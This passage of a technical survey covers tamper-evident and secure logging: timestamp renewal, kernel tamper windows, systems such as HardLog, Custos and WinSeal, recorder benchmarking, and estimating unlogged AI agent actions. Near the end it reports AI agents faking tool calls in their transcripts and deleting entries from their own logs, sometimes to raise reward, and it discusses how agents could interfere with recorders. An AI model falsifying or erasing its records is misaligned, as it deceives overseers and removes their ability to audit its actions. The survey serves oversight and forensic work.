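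The proof covers only what the monitored computer signed. If an intruder on that computer deletes an entry before the computer adds it to the graph, the cloud service can give a provably complete answer that lacks the event. Song and colleagues leave protection on the monitored computer to other methods, such as those that use forward-secure keys.

### Evidence that outlives its signatures

A hospital may need to produce a log 30 years after signing it, when someone may be able to forge signatures made with the old algorithm. Renewed timestamps can keep the old signature useful. A *timestamping authority* receives the hash of a document, adds the time and signs both, which shows that the document existed by that time.

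Suppose the hospital signs a log in 2026 and obtains a timestamp, both under algorithm A. In 2034, while A is still secure, it obtains a second timestamp under a newer algorithm, B, that covers the log, the signature and the first timestamp. In 2045 someone breaks A. An expert in 2056 can still reason as follows:

1. B is secure, so the log, its signature and the first timestamp all existed in 2034.
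2. Nobody could forge signatures under A in 2034, so the signature and the first timestamp are genuine.
3. The log therefore existed in 2026 in its present form.

The hospital must obtain a third timestamp before B fails, and keep renewing in this way for as long as it needs the log. Merkle trees keep the number of timestamps small, since one timestamp on a root can renew millions of records.

Hash functions can fail too. If only the signature algorithm is weakening, a new timestamp over the old one is enough. If the hash function is weakening, the hospital has to hash the whole log again with a better function, because a forger might otherwise find a different log that has the same hash under the old function. RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007 for long-term evidence, has a separate procedure for each case.

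Renewal works only if it happens before the algorithm fails, and outsiders may not know when that is. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the weaknesses they disclosed in December 2026 "have always existed", and the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies said the discoveries affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The joint statement doesn't mention signatures or timestamps.

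The two companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027. It makes sense for archives to renew their timestamps early too, because an unnecessary renewal wastes few resources and renewing after the algorithm has failed is worthless.

A new algorithm may be no safer than an old one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use. An archive can reduce the risk from a broken algorithm by obtaining two timestamps whose algorithms rely on different mathematics. One could use SLH-DSA, a NIST standard whose security depends only on hash functions.

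Forward-secure keys can similarly weaken over time. The seekable keys in journald rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. An intruder who could factor the number they depend on could run the key sequence backwards, recover the erased keys and tag a false history. A hash printed in a newspaper has no key to recover, so it remains good evidence as long as the hash function is secure.

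## Keeping records out of an intruder's reach

Detecting tampering doesn't restore the records an intruder destroyed. In *CUSTOS*, Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues replayed an attack on one of 100 networked machines that kept copies of one another's logs. The simulated intruder broke in through a web browser, gained administrator control and immediately erased the log. Their system detected the tampering three seconds later. Other machines had copies of all the log's entries except those from the last two seconds before the intruder took control, which included the entries that showed how the intruder did so.

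An administrator in this position knows somebody broke in but not which flaw to fix, so the same attack could work again. Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, add that without a record of what the intruder touched, analysts have to assume everything on the machine is compromised. A hospital, for example, might have to warn every patient that a stranger may have read their file.

Mishra and Sekar see deterrence as the main benefit of tamper detection, because intruders who might go unnoticed if they left the log alone will be caught if they change it. But this won't deter an intruder who only wants to hide how the attack worked.

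Detection can also raise false alarms. Ahmad, Lee and Peinado point out in *HARDLOG* that a crash can wipe recent entries or their tags from memory, so that the log fails its check even though nobody tampered with it. This makes it hard to tell a crash from an attack.

### From the kernel to safe storage

In most recorders, a new entry waits in a kernel buffer until a background program writes it to disk or sends it to another machine. On Linux the wait lasts about 25 to 250 milliseconds, according to *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020).

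The *tamper window* is the time between an event and the moment its entry is protected. For detecting tampering, the window closes when the recorder tags the entry, but for preserving the entry, it closes only when the entry reaches a place the intruder can't change. An intruder can change the machine's own disk, so the preservation window never closes for a log stored only there.

Suppose the intruder gains administrator control at time *r* and the preservation window is *w*. Entries for events before *r* − *w* are safe. If the attack takes 12 milliseconds to gain control and *w* is 100 milliseconds, the intruder can erase every trace of the attack. If *w* is 5 milliseconds, the entries from the first 7 milliseconds survive.

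Storing each entry immediately would leave an intruder no time to alter it, but the fixed overhead of every write makes this slow. Ahmad and colleagues found that sending 512 bytes over a USB 3.0 connection took about 90 microseconds, which allows only about 11,000 entries per second. The same connection carried data about 41 times as fast in 1 MB batches. A busy machine can produce hundreds of thousands of entries per second, so recorders hold entries and send them in batches.

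### Sealing each entry as it is created

Paccagnella and colleagues showed in 2020 that an intruder who gains administrator control quickly enough can remove log entries that are still waiting in memory. A later check will not detect the removal because those entries were never protected. Earlier designers of secure logs had assumed that an entry was protected as soon as its event happened. Hoang, Wu and Yuan write in *Faster Yet Safer* that the finding broke every secure logging system for Linux that existed at the time.

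In KennyLoggings, the defence that Paccagnella and colleagues propose, the kernel attaches a MAC to each entry it creates before putting the entry in the buffer. It computes each MAC under a forward-secure key that it uses only once. An intruder can still delete an entry waiting in the buffer but can no longer alter it undetected. To expose truncation, an auditor can also ask the recorder to tag a known message just before each audit.

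KennyLoggings seals an entry in about 340 nanoseconds, partly because it prepares 200,000 keys in advance. Paccagnella and colleagues report that it adds 8% to 11% overhead to programs that produce many log entries.

Mishra and Sekar measured far higher overheads. In their tests, KennyLoggings and its faster successor QuickLog2 made programs take 6 to 10 times as long on one processor core and up to about 30 times as long on eight. The overhead grows with the number of cores because they have to take turns computing tags. With the lighter workloads from the original tests, such as a QuickLog2 test on a database with only 4,000 events per second, Mishra and Sekar got results close to the original ones. Both sets of results therefore seem right for their workloads.

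### Four places to keep the log

Tags don't stop an intruder from destroying entries, so a copy has to exist somewhere the intruder can't reach. HardLog, built by Ahmad and colleagues, uses a separate device attached to the machine. Custos uses a protected area of the processor and copies on other machines. The older options are write-once drives and remote servers.

| Protection | What it must trust | Main costs | What survives a break-in |
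|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once drive | The drive | Slow writing, and replacing full drives | Entries already on the drive |
| Remote server | The server and whoever runs it | A fast, reliable network | Entries the server has received |
| HardLog | The audit device | Extra hardware and an average slowdown of 6.3% | Nearly everything up to the break-in |
| Custos | The processor's protected area and enough of the other machines | A slowdown of about 1% to 6% compared with ordinary auditing | Evidence of tampering, and copies of entries already audited |

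A write-once drive physically prevents overwriting, so somebody has to replace it when it is full. Remote administrators have to read the drive through the machine's operating system, which an intruder may control. They have no proof that the entries the system returns came from the drive. Write-once drives are also slow because manufacturers design them for archives. In Ahmad and colleagues' tests, a write-once USB drive took 128 milliseconds to store 1 MB of entries, compared with 5.9 milliseconds for HardLog's device. The write-once drive used an older type of USB connection, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

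A remote server is easier to manage. Machines can send it new entries, but it is set up to refuse changes to old ones or their deletion. Its main weakness is the network, because entries pile up on the sending machine during any interruption. An intruder may also attack the server. Paccagnella and colleagues know of no documented case of this, but they consider log servers a likely target because the software is complex and one successful attack exposes the logs of many machines.

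#### HardLog

HardLog's audit device is a small computer with its own storage. It accepts new entries but deletes old ones only when the administrator sends a cryptographically authenticated command. The administrator reads the log through the monitored machine, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the device. An intruder can block this connection but can't forge the data sent over it.

HardLog distinguishes between critical events and other events. Critical events are 11 types of system call that start programs or change permissions, which attackers often need in order to take control. Before one of these calls can run, HardLog sends its entry and all waiting entries to the device. Entries for more frequent events, such as reading a file, can wait for a limited time. The maximum delay is

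*d* = 2*t* + *c*

where *t* is the time needed to send a full buffer and *c* is the time needed to free the processor and connection for the transfer. The factor of 2 covers an entry that arrives just after a transfer has started. It has to wait for that transfer to finish and then for its own. With a 1 MB buffer, *t* is about 6 milliseconds, so *d* is 12 milliseconds plus *c*. In 1,000 runs of a program that generated entries as fast as it could, the delay stayed below 15 milliseconds. A 10 MB buffer raised it to as much as 83 milliseconds.

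The prototype cost $120. It slowed the machine by an average of 6.3% across eight ordinary programs, compared with 9.5% for Linux's standard audit system, which offers no such protection. The slowdown varied widely between programs, and was 48% for Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory.

HardLog is fail-closed, so programs that trigger logged events have to wait when the buffer or the device is full. The device also needs about a second of backup power, or an intruder could cut its power and erase entries it had received but not yet stored.

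#### Custos

Custos relies on a *trusted execution environment*, an area of the processor whose memory even the operating system can't read or change. A program in this area holds the signing key and adds each new entry to a running hash. It signs the hash only when another machine requests an audit. Hashing an entry takes under a microsecond, while signing takes over a hundred times as long, so postponing the signature lets Custos handle about a million entries per second. An intruder who controls the operating system can still delete entries but can't sign an altered log.

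The machines choose at random which others to audit, and each auditor keeps a copy of the entries it checks. An intruder who controls several machines might therefore happen to control every copy. If *f* of the *N* other machines are compromised and each batch of entries goes to *r* of them, the probability of this is

(*f*/*N*) × ((*f* − 1)/(*N* − 1)) × … × ((*f* − *r* + 1)/(*N* − *r* + 1))

If 50 of the 100 other machines are compromised, the chance that every copy of the log is on a compromised machine is about 5.9% with four copies and about 0.06% with ten. Extra copies use more storage and network capacity, but they protect the log even when an intruder has taken over half the network.

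More copies do not help with entries that no auditor has received yet. In a test with four audit requests per machine every ten seconds, 98.4% of audits came within ten seconds of the previous one. That is often enough to detect tampering quickly, but not nearly often enough to save the record of a fast attack. The 2020 finding also applies to Custos, because entries wait in the kernel's buffer before they reach the protected area.

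### Shortening the window

In *The HitchHiker’s Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran a published exploit that took control of a machine and deleted its logs in about 12 milliseconds. Their tests suggest that Ahmad and colleagues had been optimistic in expecting attacks to take hundreds of milliseconds, so that a 15-millisecond window would preserve almost all the evidence.

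Mishra and Sekar tried 15 recent exploits that give an ordinary Linux user administrator control. The three fastest took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds, including the time to stop the recorder. Most exploits are slower, but an attacker can choose a fast one. HardLog would still save the evidence if the exploit had to make one of the 11 critical calls before taking control.

| Recorder | Tamper window | Special hardware |
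|---|---|---|
| Linux Audit and Sysdig | 1 to 10 seconds on a busy machine | None |
| eAudit | About 75 to 100 ms on a busy machine, several seconds on an idle one | None |
| HardLog | Up to 15 ms for non-critical events | Audit device |
| HitchHiker | 0.1 to 1 ms | Arm processor features |
| WinSeal | Usually 0.7 to 5 ms, at most 10 ms | None |

HitchHiker, the system by Zhang and colleagues, has the shortest window because, before moving the entries, it changes the memory permissions so that the operating system can no longer access the buffer. This is faster than OmniLog's method of copying each entry to protected memory. HitchHiker's average overhead was under 6%. In the strongest attack they tested, it saved at least 97% of the entries even at its slowest setting.

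### WinSeal

WinSeal, by Mishra and Sekar, achieves almost as short a window on ordinary hardware. It sends entries to an append-only remote server. WinSeal builds on eAudit, which has an unexpectedly long window on idle machines. The researchers noticed this when a test program failed to start and the window grew instead of shrinking.

eAudit collects entries separately for each processor core and passes them on in groups of about 100. It has a time limit of 16 milliseconds for incomplete groups, but a core checks the limit only when it handles another system call. If the core goes idle, its last entries can wait for many seconds. This could help an intruder who breaks into a quiet server at night.

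WinSeal lets the cores empty each other's buffers in two ways:

- Whenever a core handles a system call, it also checks the buffer of one other core, taking them in turn. This works well on a busy machine.
- A background program wakes every 2 milliseconds. If there have been too few system calls for the cores to have checked every buffer, it has the kernel check them all.

On a busy machine the median window was under 1 millisecond, compared with 75 milliseconds for eAudit. On an idle machine it was 3.6 milliseconds, compared with about 7 seconds for eAudit. Overhead on demanding programs averaged 9.5%, of which eAudit itself accounted for 8.4 percentage points. Linux's standard audit system averaged over 300% on those programs.

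The window is short only while the network connection works. If the connection fails for a minute, an intruder can reach a minute's worth of entries. WinSeal can therefore also tag each entry, which raises the total overhead to 15%. Mishra and Sekar suggest that laptops need the tags, but that a server with a reliable connection can usually do without them.

#### Numbered entries

In KennyLoggings, the checking program counts entries to work out which key belongs to each one, so an entry lost by accident makes the check fail for every entry after it. If an overloaded machine loses entry 3, for example, the program tries the third key on entry 4, and the check fails even though nobody has altered anything.

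WinSeal gives each entry a number, stores it in the entry and uses it to select the key. If the log contains entries 1, 2, 4 and 5, the program can verify all four and report that entry 3 is missing. The numbers also establish the order of entries from different cores, which Nitro's tags do not. The cores take turns only to get a number, so they can compute the tags at the same time.

A gap in the numbers may come from ordinary overload or a deliberate flood. WinSeal leaves administrators to decide whether to treat it as a sign of an attack.

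The tags have to be simple, because the kernel code that computes them can't use loops or standard cryptographic libraries. WinSeal splits the entry into blocks, treats them as numbers *m*₀ to *m*ᵣ, and computes

tag = (*m*₀ + *m*₁*K*′ + *m*₂*K*′² + … + *m*ᵣ*K*′ʳ mod *p*) ⊕ *K*″

where *K*′ and *K*″ are the two halves of the key and *p* is a prime number. For two different entries to give the same result in the brackets, *K*′ must be a root of the difference between their polynomials. A polynomial of degree *r* has at most *r* roots, so at most *r* of the 2⁶⁴ possible values of *K*′ would work, and the intruder doesn't know *K*′. This reasoning holds only if each key tags a single entry. WinSeal needs a new key for every entry anyway to protect the earlier ones.

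WinSeal also replaces the starting key after every 65,536 entries, so a stolen key exposes less of the log. It sends each new starting key to the server inside the log, well before the key is needed. If the server doesn't confirm receiving it, WinSeal keeps using the old sequence.

### After the intruder takes control

All these designs assume that the machine was free of intruders when recording began and that its kernel reported events accurately until the break-in. After that, the intruder controls what the kernel reports and could copy patient files while the recorder sends the remote server correctly tagged entries that show nothing unusual. Paccagnella and colleagues say that every secure logging system has this limit, and Zhang and colleagues call the later entries "worthless for forensic analysis". That seems slightly too strong, because an intruder may not falsify everything. Later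 entries can still provide leads, but an investigator should confirm them with records from a machine the intruder didn't control.

The entries from just before the intruder took control are the best evidence of when it happened, and they are also the most likely to fall within the tamper window. If they disappear without a trace, an investigator may miss the break-in and trust the false entries that follow. This is a good reason to tag entries even when the window is only a few milliseconds.

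A program that can write to its own log can falsify it without breaking in, simply by writing a false entry. Shortening the time in which entries can be altered only preserves that false entry sooner. The same applies to AI agents, some of which have faked tool calls in their own transcripts, as in the cases METR investigated.

An agent that only has permission to add entries can't rewrite the record, but it can still add false ones. The component that carries out the agent's actions should therefore write the entries, using an account the agent can't control. If the agent has administrator rights, it can also interfere with any ordinary recorder on the same machine, so its actions need a recorder elsewhere, such as on the mail server that handles its messages or the database server that answers its queries.

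## Testing a recorder and estimating what it missed

Protecting a log cannot recover events that were never recorded. To find out what a recorder misses, a tester needs to know what happened from another source. The tester might run a small program whose exact behavior is known in advance. On a working service, clients can keep their own lists of requests. If nobody has a full list, the tester can use the overlap between several incomplete logs to estimate how many events are missing from all of them, but this estimate can be badly wrong without any sign of it.

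### Adding one action to a known program

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a recorder captures the closing of a file. If they ran a program that opens and closes a file, its provenance graph would also show the program starting, loading libraries and opening the file. *ProvMark* (Chan, Pasquier and colleagues, 2019) isolates the closing by comparing the graphs of two nearly identical programs. Both open the file, but only one closes it, so anything that appears only in that program's graph should be the record of the closing.

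Their testing tool, also called ProvMark, works in four stages:

1. *Recording.* ProvMark runs each program several times, starting and stopping the recorder each time.
2. *Transformation.* It converts the recorder's output into a standard list of facts about nodes (such as processes and files), the edges that connect them, and the properties of both.
3. *Generalisation.* Timestamps and process numbers change from run to run. For each program, ProvMark finds two runs whose graphs have the same shape, matches their nodes and edges, and keeps only the properties that agree.
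4. *Comparison.* It finds the smaller program's graph inside the larger program's graph and subtracts it. The remainder is the record of the extra action. If nothing remains, the recorder has usually missed the action.

Matching graphs can take exponentially longer as they grow, but most tests of a single system call finished within a few minutes.

Chan and colleagues tested three Linux recorders in their default configurations. SPADE builds its graph from the entries of Linux's standard audit system, OPUS hooks a shared library, and CamFlow uses LSM hooks in the kernel. These are the results for 44 common system calls:

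| Recorder | Captured | Missed | ProvMark could not tell | Examples of missed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 30 | 12 | 2 | Changing a file's owner |
| OPUS | 31 | 11 | 2 | Reading and writing a file |
| CamFlow | 32 | 9 | 3 | Creating a symbolic link |

The three recorders captured similar numbers of calls, but only 20 of the 44 calls were captured by all three. If someone opened a patient's file and read it, OPUS would record the opening but not the reading. ProvMark could not test the call that ends a process, because both programs it compares end, so subtracting one recording from the other removes the record of that call.

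Some calls counted as captured were recorded incompletely. No complete formal model of Linux exists to define a correct record, so a graph counted as correct if the recorder's developers accepted it. Several of those developers are co-authors of the paper. They accepted SPADE's graph for `vfork`, a call that creates a new process, even though it doesn't connect the new process to its parent. Linux's audit system reports a call only when it finishes, and a parent that calls `vfork` has to wait for its child. SPADE therefore receives reports of the child's actions before the report of the call that created it. An investigator tracing an attack backwards through this graph would be unable to get from the child to its parent.

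The test program can also cause a blank result. SPADE recorded nothing when a program set its group identity, because SPADE logs only changes and the program set the identity to its existing value.

#### Failed calls and software bugs

The three recorders treat failed calls differently. In one example, a user without administrator rights tries to replace Linux's file of user accounts by renaming another file over it, and the system refuses. SPADE's default rules cover only successful calls, so it records nothing. CamFlow can in principle record refused operations but does not record this one. OPUS records the same graph as it would for a successful rename, except that the return value is −1 instead of 0.

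Chan (2020), in *Analysing system behaviour by automatic benchmarking of system-level provenance*, takes no position on whether recorders should log failed calls, since these calls are part of the system's history but may not affect where any data came from. An investigator will usually want them logged, because a refused attempt to replace the accounts file may be the first sign of an intruder. But anyone who reads the OPUS graph without checking the return value would conclude that the attempt succeeded.

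ProvMark also exposed two bugs in SPADE. When the testers turned off the "simplify" setting, SPADE gave one property a random value, which appeared in the result as a disconnected piece of graph. The other bug was that a filter meant to merge repeated reads or writes into one edge had no effect, because it looked for a property under a different name from the one SPADE used. The developers fixed both. They can also save ProvMark's results and compare them with new ones after every software update to check whether the update has stopped the recorder from capturing something.

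ProvMark is better at showing what a recorder can capture than how reliably it does so. It had to discard any run whose graph matched no other run, because SPADE's graphs were sometimes incomplete when ProvMark stopped it too early, and CamFlow's graphs varied slightly for reasons nobody could determine. Unexplained variation is a bad sign in a source of evidence, but the final results do not show it. ProvMark also tests one call at a time on a quiet machine. CamFlow did best in these tests, but it lost at least 90% of events in most of the overload tests by Houssel and colleagues.

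#### From test programs to real logs

*Integrity Checking and Abnormality Detection of Provenance Records* (Chan, Gehani and colleagues, 2020) describes early work on using ProvMark to find abnormal parts of provenance records. *Provenance expressiveness benchmarking on non-deterministic executions* (Chan, Cheney and Bhatotia, 2021) extends ProvMark to programs whose processes run at the same time. Such a program can produce several correct graphs, because the order of its system calls varies. Two processes that make two calls each can interleave in 6 ways. With ten calls each, there are 184,756 ways, so a tester can't expect to see them all.

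More recent work examines logs of ordinary activity. In *Minding the Gap*, Kimm, Mishra and Sekar studied a dataset from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that many researchers use to test methods of detecting attacks. They found 158,850 files and 11,600 processes that appear in the dataset without being identified. They also found about 2.6 million pipes, which are channels between processes, with no recorded reads or writes.

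They then tested eAudit, the recorder that lost no events in Houssel and colleagues' tests. In a run of about 52,000 system calls, eAudit's log did not identify 75 of the 190 processes involved, mostly because they were already running when recording began. About 3% of the entries were in the wrong order. Even when a recorder captures every event, an investigator can be unable to tell which program caused a given one. Most overload tests count events, which would not reveal this problem.

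Kimm and colleagues' own system, Improv, looks up missing details in the running operating system before it writes the log to disk. In the same test, it identified every process and corrected the order of all the entries. The extra work raised the recorder's processor time from 3.1% to 5.5% of what the tested programs used. Improv has to be running when the events are recorded. It can't repair an old log, because the operating system no longer holds the details.

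### Causing faults and comparing the log with the clients' records

A program with known actions can show whether a recorder works under normal conditions. Animesh Shaw's *No Decision Without a Record* tests whether a log stays complete when the systems around it fail. The log belongs to a service that decides whether an AI agent's tool calls may run. The service follows the write-before-acting rule, so it adds each decision to a hash chain in a database before answering the agent's software, the *client*. If it can't store the decision, it replies that it is unavailable.

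The client sent about 30 requests per second for 75 seconds, gave each one a unique number and kept its own list of the answers. In most runs Shaw caused a fault after 20 seconds and ended it after 40. The 13 kinds of fault included crashing, freezing or slowing the database, cutting its network connection, filling its storage, and killing the decision service. Shaw did five runs of each fault and five without any, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests.

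After each run, Shaw killed the service so that it could not add late entries. A checking program then compared the client's list with the log, looking for decisions without a record, requests with two records and records without a request. It also verified the hash chain.

| What the client received | Requests | Requests with a record in the log |
|---|---|---|
| A decision | 125,112 | 125,112 |
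| A refusal because the service was unavailable | 29,166 | 1 |
| No answer | 1,668 | 287 |

No returned decision was missing, no request had two records, and every chain verified. Shaw judges this result by the number of faults, not the number of decisions, because decisions are at risk mainly in the few hundred milliseconds around the start or end of a fault. Shaw therefore rejects the calculation that zero losses in 125,112 decisions makes losses rarer than one in 40,000. Most kinds of fault occurred only five times, and a fault that lost a decision 45% of the time would still produce five clean runs in a row about one time in twenty. The design is a better reason to expect few losses, since the service prepares no answer until the database has confirmed the entry.

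#### A control that must fail

A checking program that finds nothing wrong may be broken. For example, if a bug made it compare the log with itself, it would never report a missing decision. The tester therefore needs to run it on a system that is known to lose records.

Shaw created one by changing a single database setting, so that the database confirmed entries before they were safely on disk. Shaw crashed the database in each of five runs. The checking program found seven missing decisions, with at least one in every run. The client had received answers to all seven requests. All five hash chains still verified, because the lost entries were the newest. With the normal setting, the same crash lost no decisions in five runs.

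The control shows that the program can find missing decisions. Shaw did not plant duplicate records, records without requests or broken chains, so the fact that the program found none of these is weaker evidence that there were none.

The experiment has other limits. Everything ran on one laptop that was also in use for other work. Shaw built both the service and the checking program. The faults stopped the database program but did not cut the power, so they did not test whether the disk keeps every write it has confirmed. The comparison also can't reveal actions an agent takes without asking the service.

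#### The speed of a complete log

Waiting for the database limits how fast the service can work. Across five repetitions, one customer's chain sustained a median of 58.5 decisions per second (range 19.4 to 63.9) while the service answered 99% of requests within half a second.

The service can add only one entry at a time to a chain, because each entry needs the hash of the previous one. Adding an entry occupied the chain for about 13 milliseconds, which allows about 77 entries per second. Waiting for the disk took only about 2.5 of those milliseconds. Four exchanges with the database took an estimated 4.5 milliseconds, and Shaw suspects that preparing the entry took most of the rest. A faster disk would therefore help only a little, but a distant database would slow the service severely. When Shaw added a delay of 50 milliseconds in each direction, the service delivered about one decision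 per second.

Each customer has a separate chain, so adding customers raises the total number of decisions handled. Four customers' chains together handled about 3.1 times as many decisions as one. A company with thousands of busy agents would have to divide its agents among several chains.

### A recorded decision is not an executed action

In Shaw's experiment, the log contained decisions for 287 requests that never received an answer. Another 4,548 decisions, or 3.6% of those returned, arrived after the two-second deadline that the service's standard client software sets. By then the client would have stopped waiting. Whether the agent's call ran would depend on how its owner had configured the client:

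| What happened | Entry in the log | Fail-closed client | Fail-open client |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service allowed the call and answered in time | "Allow" | Runs the call | Runs the call |
| The service allowed the call, but the answer was late or lost | "Allow" | Does not run it | Runs it and records that it had no decision |
| The service could not record a decision | Usually none | Does not run it | Runs it and records that it had no decision |

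An "allow" entry therefore shows that the service permitted a call, not that the call ran. An auditor who treated the log as a list of an agent's actions could wrongly accuse the agent of sending a refund.

Slow databases caused 205 of the 287 mismatches. Mismatches rarely came from the case that designers usually worry about, a crash between recording the decision and sending the answer. Shaw killed the service 15 times, which left only four decisions recorded but unanswered. The largest group of late answers came from failures of a cache, a temporary store that the service consults, because the service waited a second for each cache operation before going on without it.

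Shaw also sent 17,810 calls through the standard client software, using a tool that logged each time it ran. No fail-closed call ran without a recorded "allow". Every fail-open call that ran left a decision, a note that it had none, or both. Both appeared for 65 calls because the client stopped waiting shortly before the service recorded its decision. Counting supervised and unsupervised calls separately would count those 65 twice. Customers also have to change a setting to get the fail-closed protection, since the service's default is fail-open.

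No design can eliminate the mismatch, because saving an entry and delivering an answer over an unreliable network can't be a single step. Shaw suggests two ways to reduce it but has not tested them. The client could send its deadline with the request, so the service refuses once the deadline has passed. A fail-open client could also name the abandoned request in its note, so an auditor can match the two records.

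### Gaps in numbered entries

Shaw had a count of the requests the client sent. After a real incident, an investigator often has no such count, but numbered entries like WinSeal's can partly replace it, since each missing number marks a missing entry. Kimm and colleagues note that Linux's standard audit system and Sysdig also number their entries.

Like an unpublished hash chain, the numbers don't reveal entries missing from the end. How much this matters depends on how entries go missing. If each entry has the same independent chance *p* of being lost, the expected number missing after the last surviving entry is about

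*p* / (1 − *p*)

For *p* = 10% this is 0.11, so the investigator can almost ignore it. But if the program that forwards the entries crashes and never restarts, hundreds of entries could be missing from the end, and the investigator couldn't tell from the earlier gaps.

Gaps in the numbering also reveal only missing events that had received a number. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, simulated losses from logs of AI agents' actions and applied a counting method to the gaps to calculate a 95% interval, which should contain the true total in 95% of cases. The interval contained the true total in 94% of trials when the logs lost entries one by one at random. That figure fell to 0.2% when one action in twenty bypassed the point where actions were numbered, and to zero when the logs lost entries in blocks of 12.

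If one reliable counter numbers every action, its last value is the total, so there is nothing to estimate. Estimating is difficult when several programs share no counter and all their logs lose entries.

### Estimating the total from overlapping logs

Ecologists developed *capture-recapture* to count animals they can't observe all at once. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked. The same reasoning works for two incomplete logs of the same events.

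Suppose log A holds 80 events, log B holds 60, and 48 events are in both. Log A therefore has 48 of the 60 events in log B, or 80%. If A also captured 80% of all events, its 80 entries imply a total of 100. In general, the estimate is

*N* = *n*_A × *n*_B / *m* = 80 × 60 / 48 = 100

where *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers of events in each log and *m* is the number in both. Together the logs hold 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different events, so about 8 are missing from both. The estimate gives only their number and not what they were.

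#### Why the logs must fail independently

The calculation assumes that log A is as likely to have captured an event that B missed as one that B captured. Suppose there were really 125 events, and a network failure kept 25 of them out of both logs. The logs recorded the other 100 as before, so log A still holds 80 events, log B holds 60, and 48 are in both. The estimate is still 100, but 33 events are missing from both logs instead of 8. The investigator has the same data in both cases, so no statistical test on these logs could tell them apart.

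Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Suppose there were 100 events, A captured 80 of them, and B captured the other 20 plus 40 of the ones A captured. The two logs together are complete, but the formula gives 80 × 60 / 40 = 120, so an investigator would look for 20 events that never happened.

A third log lets an investigator measure some of the dependence between the other two. But all three logs might still have missed the same events, and some assumption about those events always remains untested.

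### Theodoro's live test

Theodoro tested the method on AI agents' work that two programs replayed, with no shared counter between them. Each run contained 316 to 353 actions, and a separate ledger recorded the true number. The estimating program had no access to this ledger. It had three other records:

- the log that each agent's own software sent out
- the access logs of the systems that received the agents' requests
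- the *end state*, meaning the final contents of the systems the agents had changed, along with any messages they had sent

Each of the two kinds of log passed through its own forwarding program. During each run, Theodoro killed both programs at the same time and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. On average, 6.8% of actions were missing from all three records.

Because the two kinds of log failed together, Theodoro combined them into one list and used the end state as the second. The end state has gaps for a different reason. If an agent changes a customer's address twice, the end state shows only the second change.

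The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23, mostly because of timing problems. If these count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, or 89.7%, so it is uncertain whether the method met the 90% target Theodoro had set in advance.

The exclusions were probably harmless. Most of the affected runs happened when the laptop had gone to sleep or was low on battery, and similar problems occurred in runs without a simulated failure. Twenty of the 23 excluded runs left a full record, and the interval was right in 19 of them. But all the runs drew on the same 216 recorded sessions, so they are weaker evidence than 277 separate tests would be.

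In 223 of the 277 runs, the estimate was closer to the truth than gap counting was. Its median error was 3.9 actions, compared with 14.3 for gap counting. The comparison was not quite fair, because gap counting did not use the end state. When Theodoro left out the end state and applied capture-recapture to only the two kinds of log, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. An investigator should therefore choose a second record that fails for different reasons from the first. For example, the mail server's list of sent messages would be more useful than another log that passes through the same forwarding program.

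### When the estimate fails without warning

Before the live test, Theodoro ran four studies in which the original logs were complete and a program removed entries from them. Each of the following problems made the interval less reliable than the 90% target:

| Problem | Interval included the true total | Without the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator matches entries by what the action did, in office tasks | 89.3% | 94.8% |
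| The same, in computer administration tasks | 40.1% | 94.6% |
| Agent runs many actions through one tool, and no log lists them separately | 75.9% | 94.9% |
| Log loses all the entries from one script together | 46.9% | 95.2% |
| Logs lose 20% more of the actions that the end state does not show | 18.7% | 95.2% |
| Logs lose 12 consecutive actions together | 55.9% | 95.2%, with a wider interval |

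Entries are hard to match across logs when events look alike. If an agent issues two identical refunds, an investigator may match one log's entry for the first refund with another log's entry for the second, creating a false overlap. Unique identifiers solve the problem only if nobody can copy or forge them. When Theodoro duplicated 5% of the entries in all three logs, the interval contained the true value in 9.4% of trials. When 5% of the entries were forgeries, it never contained the true value.

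In the study with the shared tool, the agent ran 86% of its actions through scripts, and the logs recorded each script as a single entry. The estimate nearly always showed that something was missing, but it did the same when no such tool existed, so an investigator could not have used the estimate to discover the unlisted actions.

The result for actions hidden from the end state is the most worrying, because a small difference made the interval unreliable. When the logs lost 10% more of these actions, the interval contained the true value in 65% of trials. At 20% more, it did so in 19%, yet it was barely wider than usual, so the estimate looked as precise as before. With much larger differences the interval became reliable again, but only because it grew from its normal width of 39 actions to about 1,900, which is too wide to be useful.

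#### Six conditions

From these studies Theodoro derives six conditions for using the method:

1. No reliable counter numbers every action. If one does, the investigator should read the counter instead.
2. The investigator can match entries for the same action exactly, for example by an identifier that the AI model can't change.
3. At least two logs list every action separately, whichever route it took, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
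4. One of the records is of a different kind from the others, such as the end state.
5. The actions that the logs lose together are as visible in that record as all other actions.
6. The calculation of the interval allows for losses in blocks.

An investigator has to check these conditions by studying how the systems work, because the estimate doesn't show when one of them fails. The fifth is the hardest to check because it concerns actions that the logs did not record. In the live test, the end state showed 59.6% of the actions that both kinds of log had lost and 60.4% of the rest, which is close to ideal. But the agents' sessions started at different times, so each failure affected the beginning of some sessions and the end of others. The end state showed only 44% of actions from the first fifth of a session, compared with 81% from the last fifth, because later work often replaced earlier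 work. If a failure had removed the start of every session, the estimate would have been too low by about a third of the number of actions lost.

The live test also involved only accidental losses. An intruder who covers their tracks deletes the same events from every log they can reach and may restore the files they changed. This extreme form of dependence leaves no overlap from which to estimate the deleted events. AI agents can cause the same problem. Theodoro cites a study in which agents deleted entries from their own logs when told to, and sometimes without instruction when it increased their reward. An investigator can use capture-recapture to estimate how much a faulty network lost, but a low estimate is not evidence that nobody deleted anything.

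## Crash recorders in aircraft and road vehicles

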